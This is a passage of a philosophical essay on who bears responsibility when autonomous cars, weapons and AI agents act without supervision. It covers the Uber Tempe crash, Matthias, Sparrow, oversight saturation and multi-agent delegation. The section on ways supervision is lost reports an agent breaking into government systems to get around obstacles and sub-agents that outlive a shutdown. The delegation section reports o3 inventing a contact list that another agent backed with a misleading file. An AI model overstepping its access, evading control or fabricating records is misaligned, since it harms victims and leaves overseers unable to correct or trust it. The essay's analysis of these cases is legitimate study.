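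### The other people involved

Many of the decisions that led to Herzberg's death were made long before that night. Uber had originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to make notes about the car's behaviour. In autumn 2017 it gave both tasks to a single operator, reasoning that a new tablet had made the notes easier to take. The change let Uber run more cars, but it also removed a colleague who might have spotted Herzberg, or whose presence might have kept Vasquez off her phone.

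The car, a Volvo, came with emergency braking, which Uber switched off while Uber's own system was driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber could also have discovered that its operators were not watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it occasionally checked the camera footage and identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. Afterwards, Uber took steps that it could have taken earlier. It put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed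 cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds.

Nearly all these decisions had a reason, and different people may have made them. An attentive operator would probably have made up for every one of them that night. The problem of many hands can therefore arise inside a single company, without the separate partnerships that concern de Jong. Some people's share of the responsibility could still be large. The people who removed the second operator had months to think about what might go wrong, while Vasquez had seconds. They also had evidence that operators used their phones.

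The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak regulation of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. Of these parties, criminal prosecutors dealt only with Uber and Vasquez. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), whose office took the case because the local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that she pleaded not guilty.

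The case ended on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car, Newsday reported. These arguments are compatible, since Uber can share the blame even if Vasquez failed to do her job.

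The other well-known American prosecution followed a similar course. Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot in December 2019 when his car left a freeway at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received probation, according to TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist*. The victims' families sued both him and Tesla. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued that drivers should be held responsible for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but that Tesla's engineers should also know people will come to trust such systems too much.

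### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blaming the human operator can similarly protect the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the early blame fell on the control-room operators, although an indicator light had misled them into thinking a valve was closed.

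Elish's term fits the Tempe case only in part. Vasquez had a clear view and enough time to react, so she had more control over the outcome than the term suggests, but the company was well protected. She may have deserved the blame she got while others escaped blame they deserved. The term is most accurate when the operator had little control, and the facts of each case must establish this before the term can count as a criticism.

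Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people tend to shift blame from machines to humans in this way. American participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. In the main versions, the car has a primary driver, who steers, and a secondary driver, who monitors and can overrule the first. Either driver can be a person or a machine. When the secondary driver wrongly intervened and steered a car on a safe course into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

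The results were different when the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, as in Tempe. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine, though both had made a mistake. The size of the difference varied widely between the five studies.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 recruited online | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
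| 2 | 382 recruited online | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 recruited online | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 recruited online | Mock newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Mock newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The participant numbers for studies 2 and 3 count only the people who read about cars shared by a human and a machine. In studies 1 to 3, the scores combine ratings of blame with ratings of how far each driver caused the death. The team found the effect in all five studies, but it was smallest in the sample that best represents the public. Awad and Levine suggest that juries may be too lenient with carmakers, and that legislators should therefore set safety standards rather than leave them to the courts. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that, especially as jurors hear far more evidence than anyone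 reading a short article.

The paper provides better evidence about the machine's share of the blame. In the first study, participants gave a machine that steered badly 68 points if another machine was monitoring it and 57 if a human was, although it had done the same thing in both cases. In the second, a fully automated car scored 76 points, and a machine that steered under human supervision scored 60. So the presence of a human supervisor seems to shift some of the blame away from the machine and the company that made it.

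It is less clear that people blame supervisors because of their supervisory role. In the representative sample, having the last chance to act made no reliable difference to a driver's score. Participants gave extra blame both to humans who steered and to humans who monitored. None of the experiments included a human supervisor who could not have prevented the death, so they cannot show whether people would excuse one.

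### A supervisor in name only

A supervisor reliably provides a person to question, but that person's answers may be wrong or incomplete. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it, so the NTSB relied on the data. She could also answer only for her own part. The engineers who chose to delay braking by a second would have to explain that choice, whether or not anyone sat at the wheel.

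If a parked truck had hidden Herzberg until one second before the impact, when the car was 18 metres away and needed 20 to stop, even a perfectly alert operator could not have saved her. Blaming the operator for not braking would make no more sense than blaming a manager who was at home. Investigators would have to ask whether Uber should have tested the car on that road, at that speed and with those brakes, just as they would if the seat had been empty. For the purposes of blame, nominal supervision is therefore much closer to no supervision than to real supervision. It may be worse than no supervision for the operator, who is the obvious person to accuse, and for the public, if the accusation stops people from looking further.

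People who supervise AI agents are under less time pressure than the operator of a self-driving car. A car moving at 44 miles per hour cannot wait for its operator to decide, but a program about to sign a contract can. If the agent has to stop and ask, as Yao proposes for costly steps, its user can take as long as they like. Having more time doesn't make users more attentive, though. A user who has approved two hundred harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, much as Vasquez may have stopped expecting the car to fail. That approval then counts as consent, even if the developer made the requests so frequent that nobody could have read them all.

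Some supervisors know they cannot do the job. An operator who realises she keeps losing track of the road after an hour can tell her manager or ask to stop. If she says nothing, she may be partly to blame for a later crash, though for keeping quiet rather than for failing to brake. If she reports it and the company sends her out again, the company bears most of the blame.

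## What goes missing when nobody supervises?

Much of the debate about responsibility gaps goes back to two papers, one about machines that learn and one about weapons that choose their own targets. Both depend heavily on there being nobody who could watch the machine and stop it in time.

### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. If someone uses a machine according to its manual and it causes damage, people hold the user responsible. If the machine does something the manual rules out, they hold the manufacturer responsible. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everybody knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Users have control over a machine because they can learn from the manual what it will do.

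Matthias thinks this practice breaks down for machines that learn while in use. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, and she cannot have that without knowing how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so its maker cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation and cannot write a manual that tells the user.
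3. Supervision often cannot make up for this, because it is impossible in principle or too expensive.
4. So nobody has enough control to be responsible for some of the harm these machines do.
5. Society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap. It will not give them up, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

He supports the second step with a history of programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction, but someone who trains a neural network can test it without being able to read what it has learned, which is stored as a large set of numbers. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, which makes mistakes unavoidable, and it may go on learning this way after its maker has sold it.

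Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn where to wait. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they learn to wait there, and they have to relearn when it ends. One day they leave an executive stranded on that floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may have a mathematical proof that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but the proof does not predict what the lifts will do on a given morning. Matthias considers statistics equally useless here, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts perform close to their best does not settle who is responsible for the others.

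That conclusion seems hasty. A manufacturer who knows that three lifts in a hundred will perform badly knows enough to warn buyers or to stop selling them. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling dangerous lifts without a proper warning.

He gives two reasons why supervision can fail. Sometimes the machine has information that people lack, as with a radar-based flight control system or the cancer program in a village without a pathologist. In other cases it works too fast or handles too many variables for anyone to follow, as with the software that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building or the computer that runs a nuclear power plant.

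The argument depends more on this third step than on unpredictability, which excuses people who had to decide in advance but not someone who can respond at the time. Suppose an attendant stands in the lobby on the 34th floor with a button that calls a lift. He can predict the lifts no better than the manufacturer can, but he can see the executive waiting, so he is to blame if he ignores her.

A lack of supervision can also be enough to excuse someone when the machine doesn't learn. The vehicle that the Mars technician could not save doesn't learn, and Matthias calls its loss an accident, whose cost society shares through taxes or insurance. He then imagines a vehicle that learns from video images which ground is easy to cross, and drives into a hole by itself. The learning gives the programmer an excuse, since the vehicle gathered the misleading data on Mars, but the technician would have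 had an excuse without it.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007) makes the other argument in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has given a confused order. The AI acts for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

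Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Combatants owe their enemies that much respect, and they owe the victims' families an explanation of who killed their relatives and why. So he looks for someone who could bear this responsibility.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the people who use it anyway take on the risk. Sparrow thinks that even without a warning, blaming careful programmers for the choices of a weapon that learns would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

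Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An artillery officer is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for the cruise missiles and torpedoes of his time. He thinks the rule becomes unfair once the weapon chooses its own targets.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering that other people would take seriously. Neglecting a machine's maintenance, for example, would not satisfy a victim's brother who asked whether it had suffered enough. Sparrow sees no prospect of a machine that meets this condition.

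Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle decides for himself whom to shoot, so the adults who sent him do not control his choice. Yet he is too young to understand fully what he is doing, so he isn't responsible either. Like an autonomous weapon, he has enough independence to weaken the adults' responsibility but not enough to take it on. This problem doesn't depend on children being unreliable, since Sparrow thinks a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

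Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because either nobody would be held responsible for the victims' deaths or an officer would be punished for something he could not control. Matthias expects people to keep using learning machines and wants morality and law to adapt.

The comparison with child soldiers doesn't obviously support Sparrow, because people readily blame commanders who send children to war. He could reply that the commanders are to blame for using children, but that this leaves open whether they are also to blame for each killing.

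If an officer stands next to a child soldier, sees him aim at prisoners, and could push the rifle aside but doesn't, the officer is to blame for their deaths, however independent the child's decision was. Sparrow accepts the equivalent point about weapons, saying that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term.

His argument therefore depends on the prediction that armies will remove this person. He expects the pace of battle, especially in the air, to leave humans too little time to decide. The radio link between weapon and operator is also easy to attack. Once one country has weapons that work without oversight, its rivals will have a strong incentive to build them too.

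Even when a human approves each action, that may not be enough to make them responsible for it. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the software marks a friendly aircraft as an enemy, the pilot still decides whether to fire but doesn't know what he is firing at. He meets the control condition, but whether he meets the knowledge condition depends on whether he had reason to distrust the display.

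### Six ways to lose supervision

Supervision can disappear in at least six ways, which have different effects on blame.

| How supervision ends | Control | Knowledge | Identifiable person | When the loss comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Given up in advance | General risk known | Yes | Before the act |
| Speed | Lost | Often kept | Yes | During the act |
| Number | Lost in practice | Lost | Yes | During the act |
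| Lost contact | Lost | Lost | Yes | During, and until contact returns |
| Neglect | Available but unused | Missing, though someone should have had it | Usually | Before or during the act |
| Escape | Lost | Lost | Not always | During and after the act |

A taxi company that removes the safety driver from its cars chooses to give up supervision, and so does a user who lets an agent act without approval. The people who make this choice are easy to identify, and they usually know roughly what they are risking.

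Users who seem to have chosen not to supervise an agent may still be supervising it to some extent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a finding by the AI company Anthropic that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt their agents more often. Presumably some of these users no longer check each step but still watch the whole task, so the agent remains supervised.

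When a machine acts too fast for its supervisor to intervene, she may know exactly what is going wrong but lack the control to prevent it. Some tasks, such as emergency braking and air combat, require that speed. But software that deletes files in a fraction of a second could pause for an hour first, and if it doesn't, its designers have chosen to do without a supervisor.

Large numbers have the opposite effect, because they mainly take away knowledge. In an invented example, a company runs fifty agents that each take twelve actions a minute, and employs one person who can check one action a minute. The agents take 600 actions a minute, so she sees one in 600. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, she checks 480 of 288,000 actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents take about 29 harmful actions per shift, and she comes across one roughly every 21 shifts. She could stop any harmful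 action she knew about in time, but she almost never knows about them.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They suggest that software should handle minor, reversible actions and leave the serious ones to people. In the example, the software could pass on at most one action in 600. At one in 100, the reviewer would receive six a minute and fall behind at once. Reid and colleagues also recommend capping each reviewer's workload, and slowing or pausing the agents when the work exceeds the cap. The manager who assigned one person to fifty agents could have done this arithmetic beforehand, so he is largely responsible for her ignorance.

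A machine can also lose contact with the people in charge of it. Matthias says that autonomous agents act beyond their creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may learn of a fault long after it could have been corrected. His examples are spacecraft, missiles and programs that index the internet. Designers can decide in advance what a machine should do when the connection fails, and the safest rule is often to stop. Armies have a reason to reject that rule because, as Sparrow points out, an enemy could then disable a whole robot force by attacking its communications.

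The case for a responsibility gap is weakest when supervision is missing through neglect. Uber could have reviewed the camera footage of its operators before the Tempe crash, and its failure to do so does not excuse it. Reid and colleagues describe a case that is harder to notice, in which a company shuts down an agent without realising that the agent's sub-agents are still running. A time limit on each sub-agent would solve the problem, and someone should have set one.

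Overseers who seem negligent have sometimes lost the skills they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed. An overseer who misses an error because she has lost the skill to recognise it may not be at fault, but her employer may be if it relied on her judgement while giving her no chance to maintain it.

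Finally, escape means that a system gets past the limits people set for it. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on healthcare broke into an Australian government website and reached three other government systems. It had met obstacles in its search for information and worked around them. OpenAI took almost three months to notify the government. Until then, the government could not demand an explanation from the company, although one existed.

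In other cases someone is responsible for the harm, but the victims don't know whom to ask and may spend months finding out. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public repository of reusable software, to suspend new registrations. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some of the package names contained "oai". OpenAI says it is investigating.

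Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control. Of the six ways supervision can go missing, escape best fits that description. In the others, somebody either chose not to supervise or could have seen that supervision would fail, which is why many who reply to Matthias and Sparrow look for blame in the decision to release the system.

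### Agents that set tasks for other agents

Supervision becomes even harder when agents delegate. A user might ask an assistant to organise a conference. The assistant asks one agent to book a venue and another to send invitations, and the venue agent delegates the payment to a fourth. The user has dealt only with the assistant and may not know that the others exist. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, says that when a task spreads across thousands of sub-agents, nobody can easily reconstruct afterwards who or what decided each step.

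When people in a company delegate work, the chain of command usually determines who is ultimately responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that groups of agents have no equivalent. The coordinating agent is nominally in charge but sees little of how its sub-agents reach their results, and the sub-agents control what happens without having the wider context.

Reid and colleagues distinguish which agent caused a harm from which person authorised it. In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes on the request in plain text without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes, as is usually correct, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Each agent acted reasonably given the information it had. The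 mistake is still easy to find and fix, for instance with a form that the booking agent cannot process until someone fills in the departure airport. One company runs both agents, so it is also clear who should fix it.

Reid and colleagues list three reasons why finding the cause can be harder than this. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete but not show which step was decisive. Or there may be no decisive step, because many reasonable actions together caused the harm.

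Records are often incomplete because each handover needs its own entry. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an outside tool and receives sensitive data. The log records what B did but not that A assigned the task. Omissions are more likely in long chains. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of being logged properly (an invented figure), a chain of ten handovers would have a complete record only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

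The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files, shows how hard it can be to identify the decisive step. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested that the list existed. Other agents treated the file as proof, and four of them spent four days looking for the contacts, although people kept telling them that there were none. The false claim came from o3, but it might have had no effect without the file, or if the agents had accepted the correction. It is also odd to call this a lack of supervision, since people were watching and knew what was wrong. Someone did eventually step in, but only after days.

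Establishing which person authorised an action can be just as difficult. Reid and colleagues attribute the problem within a single organisation to avoidable flaws, such as shared accounts, which they say existing standards can fix. But *AI Identity* (2026) says that by the third or fourth handover in a longer chain, no current protocol can prove which person authorised a particular agent to take a particular action. Engineers have proposed that agents sign each handover and pass on fewer permissions every time, but these proposals are not yet ready for general use.

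Permissions can also be misleading. An agent without permission to make payments can ask one that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as approved. The log then shows a payment by an agent with the right permission, although no person agreed to it.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that agents and the people around them tend to treat an agent's owner as responsible, although the agents do not reliably act as if they were accountable to that owner. It also argues that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that are hard to untangle.

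*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes an accountability vacuum in long chains of delegation, where nobody can reasonably expect a user to check the work of an agent many steps away. It proposes "liability firebreaks", fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. An agent cannot pay compensation, so in practice a company would have to accept liability on its behalf. Asking the user restores supervision at that point, unless the requests come so often that the user stops reading them. The paper also warns against adding a person to the chain as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

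A long chain of delegation can hide a responsible person without creating a responsibility gap. If someone tells an agent to steal money and it delegates the theft five times, he is to blame whether or not investigators can find him, like the litterer who dropped the chewing gum. But the user who asked for a conference may not have known that a fourth agent would handle a payment, and perhaps had no reason to find out, so the chain weakens her responsibility as well as hiding it.

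### Can the shares add up?

In April 2026 two researchers offered a mathematical argument that responsibility sometimes cannot be divided at all. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, model people and machines as members of a network who influence one another. For each type of outcome, every member receives a share of responsibility between zero and one. They argue that any acceptable division must meet four requirements:

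- Attributability: only members who had some causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
- Foreseeability: a member's share is no larger than the probability with which that member, given what it did and knew, could have expected the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member receives more than a token share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to one.

The result depends on a quantity called compound autonomy, the product of two numbers between zero and one. The first is how often the machine acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.75, compound autonomy is 0.6.

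It also requires a loop of influence with at least one person and one machine. In their hospital example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic program.

The proof, for a loop of *k* members, goes as follows:

1. Some outcomes arise only from the way the members of the loop react to one another. Nobody outside the loop affects them, so by attributability nobody outside can have a share.
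2. Let *A* be the lowest compound autonomy of any machine in the loop. To foresee the outcome, each member would have to predict decisions that the machines base on private information. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no member can expect the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*.
3. By foreseeability, no share can exceed 1 − *A*, so the *k* shares together cannot exceed *k*(1 − *A*).
4. By completeness, the shares must add up to one. That is possible only if *k*(1 − *A*) is at least one, which means that *A* is at most 1 − 1/*k*.

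The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest loop in the network. It is 1/2 for a loop of two, such as one person and one machine, and 3/4 for a loop of four.

| Members in the loop | Threshold | Compound autonomy | Largest possible share | Largest possible total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.60 | None |
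| 4 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The proof relies on capped shares that don't add up to one. It never uses non-vacuity, although the theorem lists it among its four requirements. The capped shares also explain the odd result in the table that a larger loop can tolerate more autonomy. Each extra member brings another share, so adding people makes responsibility easier to divide, whereas the problem of many hands suggests the reverse.

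Machines can hold shares of responsibility too, and in the loop of two the machine has half of the 0.80. If Sparrow is right that machines cannot be responsible, the person's 0.40 is the only responsibility anyone can have. In any loop with only one person, that person's share would then be less than one whenever autonomy is above zero.

The result doesn't cover systems without a loop, and many unsupervised systems have none. If a user sends out an agent, never looks at what it does and never affects it again, influence runs in only one direction. Loops are more typical when people and machines keep responding to one another, as they do when someone supervises. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated networks, but as they say, this only checks that the model is consistent. They also assumed the autonomy scores in their examples. Their hospital loop scores 0.175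 and a group of trading programs scores 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667.

The second step of the proof also appears to be wrong. Suppose that *A* is 0.9 and that the loop causes a delay on seven days out of ten. An operator who knows only this record would expect a delay with a probability of about 0.7, yet the proof limits that probability to 0.1. Because she cannot predict the machine's private decisions, her forecast stays close to the usual frequency of the outcome, which need not be low. The proof shows only that if every share is at most 1 − *A*, the shares cannot add up to one above the threshold.

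Rare outcomes expose a problem with the foreseeability requirement itself, even when no autonomous system is involved. If a drunk driver has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on the way home and does so, the requirement limits his share of the blame to a thousandth. Almost nobody would accept that. The driver should have known that he was endangering people, and the low probability of a death does not reduce his blame proportionally.

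The theorem depends most on completeness, the requirement that individual shares add up to all of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring the shares to add up to only a fraction *g* of it, which raises the threshold to 1 − *g*/*k*, so a loop of two that has to account for only half of the responsibility has a threshold of 0.75. They acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, which they think some African and Confucian traditions would allow. They also suggest assigning responsibility to groups of members instead of individuals.

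Completeness, like de Jong's worry about small shares, assumes a fixed amount of responsibility to hand out. The example of the two bank robbers counts against that assumption in both cases. Courts can likewise hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm.

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness by arguing that unassigned responsibility leaves a gap in governance. That concern is reasonable when the question is who pays or who has to explain. Applied to blame, completeness would mean that every harm is somebody's fault, including the loss of the Mars vehicle.

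## Is whoever released the system to blame for what it does later?

A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian by the time he sees her. People still blame him, because he was sober when he drove to the bar and knew he would be driving home. On a tracing account, he is to blame for the collision because of his earlier decision to drive there.

Every harm has many earlier choices behind it, so tracing blame back to them has to be selective. People blame a drunk driver for drinking, but not for buying his car or living in his town, because he controlled the choice to drink, should have seen that it would endanger others, and had no good enough reason for it. If someone had secretly spiked his lemonade, he might have been just as dangerous on the road without having chosen to drink. If he had been drinking at home and drove only because his daughter was bleeding and no ambulance could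 reach them, many people would excuse him at least in part.

With an unsupervised system, the earlier choice is usually easy to find, because somebody switched the system on and somebody decided that nobody would watch it. A taxi company may have been right to put its cars on the road but wrong to take out the safety drivers. Removing the drivers would then be both what the company did wrong and the reason nobody could stop the car. Drunkenness is likewise both the wrong and the explanation in the other case.

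### Unpredictability is not enough of an excuse

Suppose a man builds a cannon that fires in random directions and switches it on in a crowded park. He cannot predict whom it will hit, but that does not excuse him, because the unpredictability is what made it wrong to switch the cannon on. Nyholm and Köhler both argue along these lines.

Himmelreich (2019) points out in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that Sparrow agrees unpredictability alone is no excuse. Sparrow's argument also needs the claim that the weapon's own choice of targets comes between the officer and the deaths.

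Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, doubt that a machine's choice can leave nobody fully responsible for a death. They accept that this sometimes happens when the killer is only partly responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a British toddler, and Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they have no doubt that someone was fully responsible for killings by child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Its leader, Joseph Kony, armed those children and led them into situations where unjust killings were likely.

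Kony also wanted people killed, so Simpson and Müller add a case in which nobody wants to cause harm. Learners need to practise driving, but handing a learner the keys and leaving them to drive alone is negligent, even if they can almost drive. People who release a machine are in the same position as whoever hands over the keys, because they gave the machine its task and the means to carry it out.

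The comparison breaks down once the learner passes the test. From then on the new driver, not the instructor, is responsible for any crash. When a machine passes a test, the people who release it have a much better defence, but the machine doesn't take over the responsibility they no longer bear. If there is a gap in responsibility, it is most likely to appear after careful people have tested a system properly and released it.

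The random cannon is also more obviously dangerous than most systems. Someone who downloads an AI agent to sort invoices doesn't know how often it will do something harmful. Himmelreich still thinks the knowledge condition is easy to meet, at least for commanders. He thinks anyone can foresee that no weapon distinguishes perfectly between legitimate and illegitimate targets. Armies also test weapons and pass on the failure rates, and he thinks people must meet a higher standard of knowledge when more is at stake.

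Blaming people for harm they could foresee works for commanders who have seen the system's failure rates. But if it is enough to foresee that something might go wrong, too many people would be to blame, because anyone who lends out a bicycle can foresee that. Blame should depend more on how likely and serious the harm was, and on whether the person tried to find out.

### What the person who releases a system controls

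Himmelreich's main argument is about control. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen in any of them without that order. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time therefore controls whether the compound is bombed, even though a machine does the bombing.

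In a second case, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and then has no contact with it. He does not control whether it bombs a particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances it would have picked another target or none. But he controls whether it might bomb any targets. Himmelreich argues that this is enough to satisfy the control condition.

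To support this, Himmelreich imagines a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but he is obviously responsible. To show that responsibility doesn't depend on malice, Himmelreich gives another example, in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing the risk. The climber and a ranger die. The head of the team has to answer for the decision to send them, and is to blame for it if it was negligent or reckless.

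Sparrow never denied that officers control whether to send a weapon out, and "some targets might be bombed" means little more than that. Himmelreich's argument is useful because it shows that a person can satisfy the control condition by controlling a risk. Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for taking that risk, but rejects the idea that the commander is responsible for the particular deaths.

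Wood (2024) argues that, despite the hype about autonomous weapons, one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows from it. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) also opposes definitions of human control that would rule out fully autonomous weapons, arguing that people can keep control of such systems, and responsibility for them, if they use them to extend their own will.

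He is surely right that it is usually obvious who made the decision, especially in an army, where somebody must give the order. The phrase "everything that follows" is harder to accept if it means blame. We may know who sent the mountain rescuers and still be unsure whether they should have gone.

### Reckless, negligent and reasonable releases

Whether the releaser is to blame depends mostly on how good the decision to release the system was. Suppose a robotaxi's software often overlooks cyclists at dusk. If the company knows this and sends the cars out at dusk anyway, the release is reckless. It is negligent if the company never tested the cars at dusk, although any competent company would have. If the company tests them, fixes what it can and keeps them off the road when they are still too dangerous, the release is reasonable, even though a cyclist may still get hurt because of a fault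 nobody found.

Judging whether whoever released a system is to blame requires some idea of how safe the system should have been. Simpson and Müller use an engineering term, the tolerance level, for how reliable a system ought to be. Their example is a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the official who inspected it. But if rain expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough to survive would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. If the engineer met the legal standard but excusably didn't realise it was too lax, they think the public is responsible.

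A single failure may show nothing about whether a system was reliable enough. Simpson and Müller suppose that a malaria drug ought to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. If one patient hallucinates, only figures for all the patients could show whether anybody sold a bad drug. Likewise, one crash by a driverless car is weak evidence that the company was careless. Simpson and Müller add that the drug's maker may still owe the patient compensation.

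Simpson and Müller set two conditions for autonomous weapons. The weapons must put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Civilians do not consent to the risk, but Simpson and Müller compare them to villagers below a new dam. The dam could burst, but each villager has reason to accept it if it is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents. If weapons that meet both conditions kill, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody is to blame for those deaths, in their view.

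The two conditions can conflict. A driverless taxi fleet might be safer than human drivers, and slightly safer still with a safety driver in every car. The second condition seems to require the safety drivers. But if their wages made the fleet too expensive to run, the city would go back to ordinary taxis and more people would die. Simpson and Müller take cost into account in the case of the bridge, and it is hard to see why it should not count here.

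### Five deaths instead of twelve

The hardest case is a system that was reasonable to release. In an invented example, a city of a million people has taxis whose human drivers can be expected to kill twelve people a year. A company proposes to replace them with driverless cars that would kill five. It has tested the cars thoroughly and has no affordable way to make them safer.

If the deaths are independent, the chance of a year without any is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent, so the company can be more than 99 percent sure that its cars will kill somebody that year, but it cannot predict who. On average, a resident has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being killed by one of its cars during the year.

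Simpson and Müller adopt the philosopher James Lenman's principle that people who impose a risk must aim their precautions at the safety of each person affected, not just at reducing total harm. Two fleets can kill the same number of people even if only one was deployed with such precautions.

| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100,000 cyclists | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Deaths among 900,000 other people | 10 | 4 | 1 |
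| Total deaths | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| A cyclist's risk of death | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

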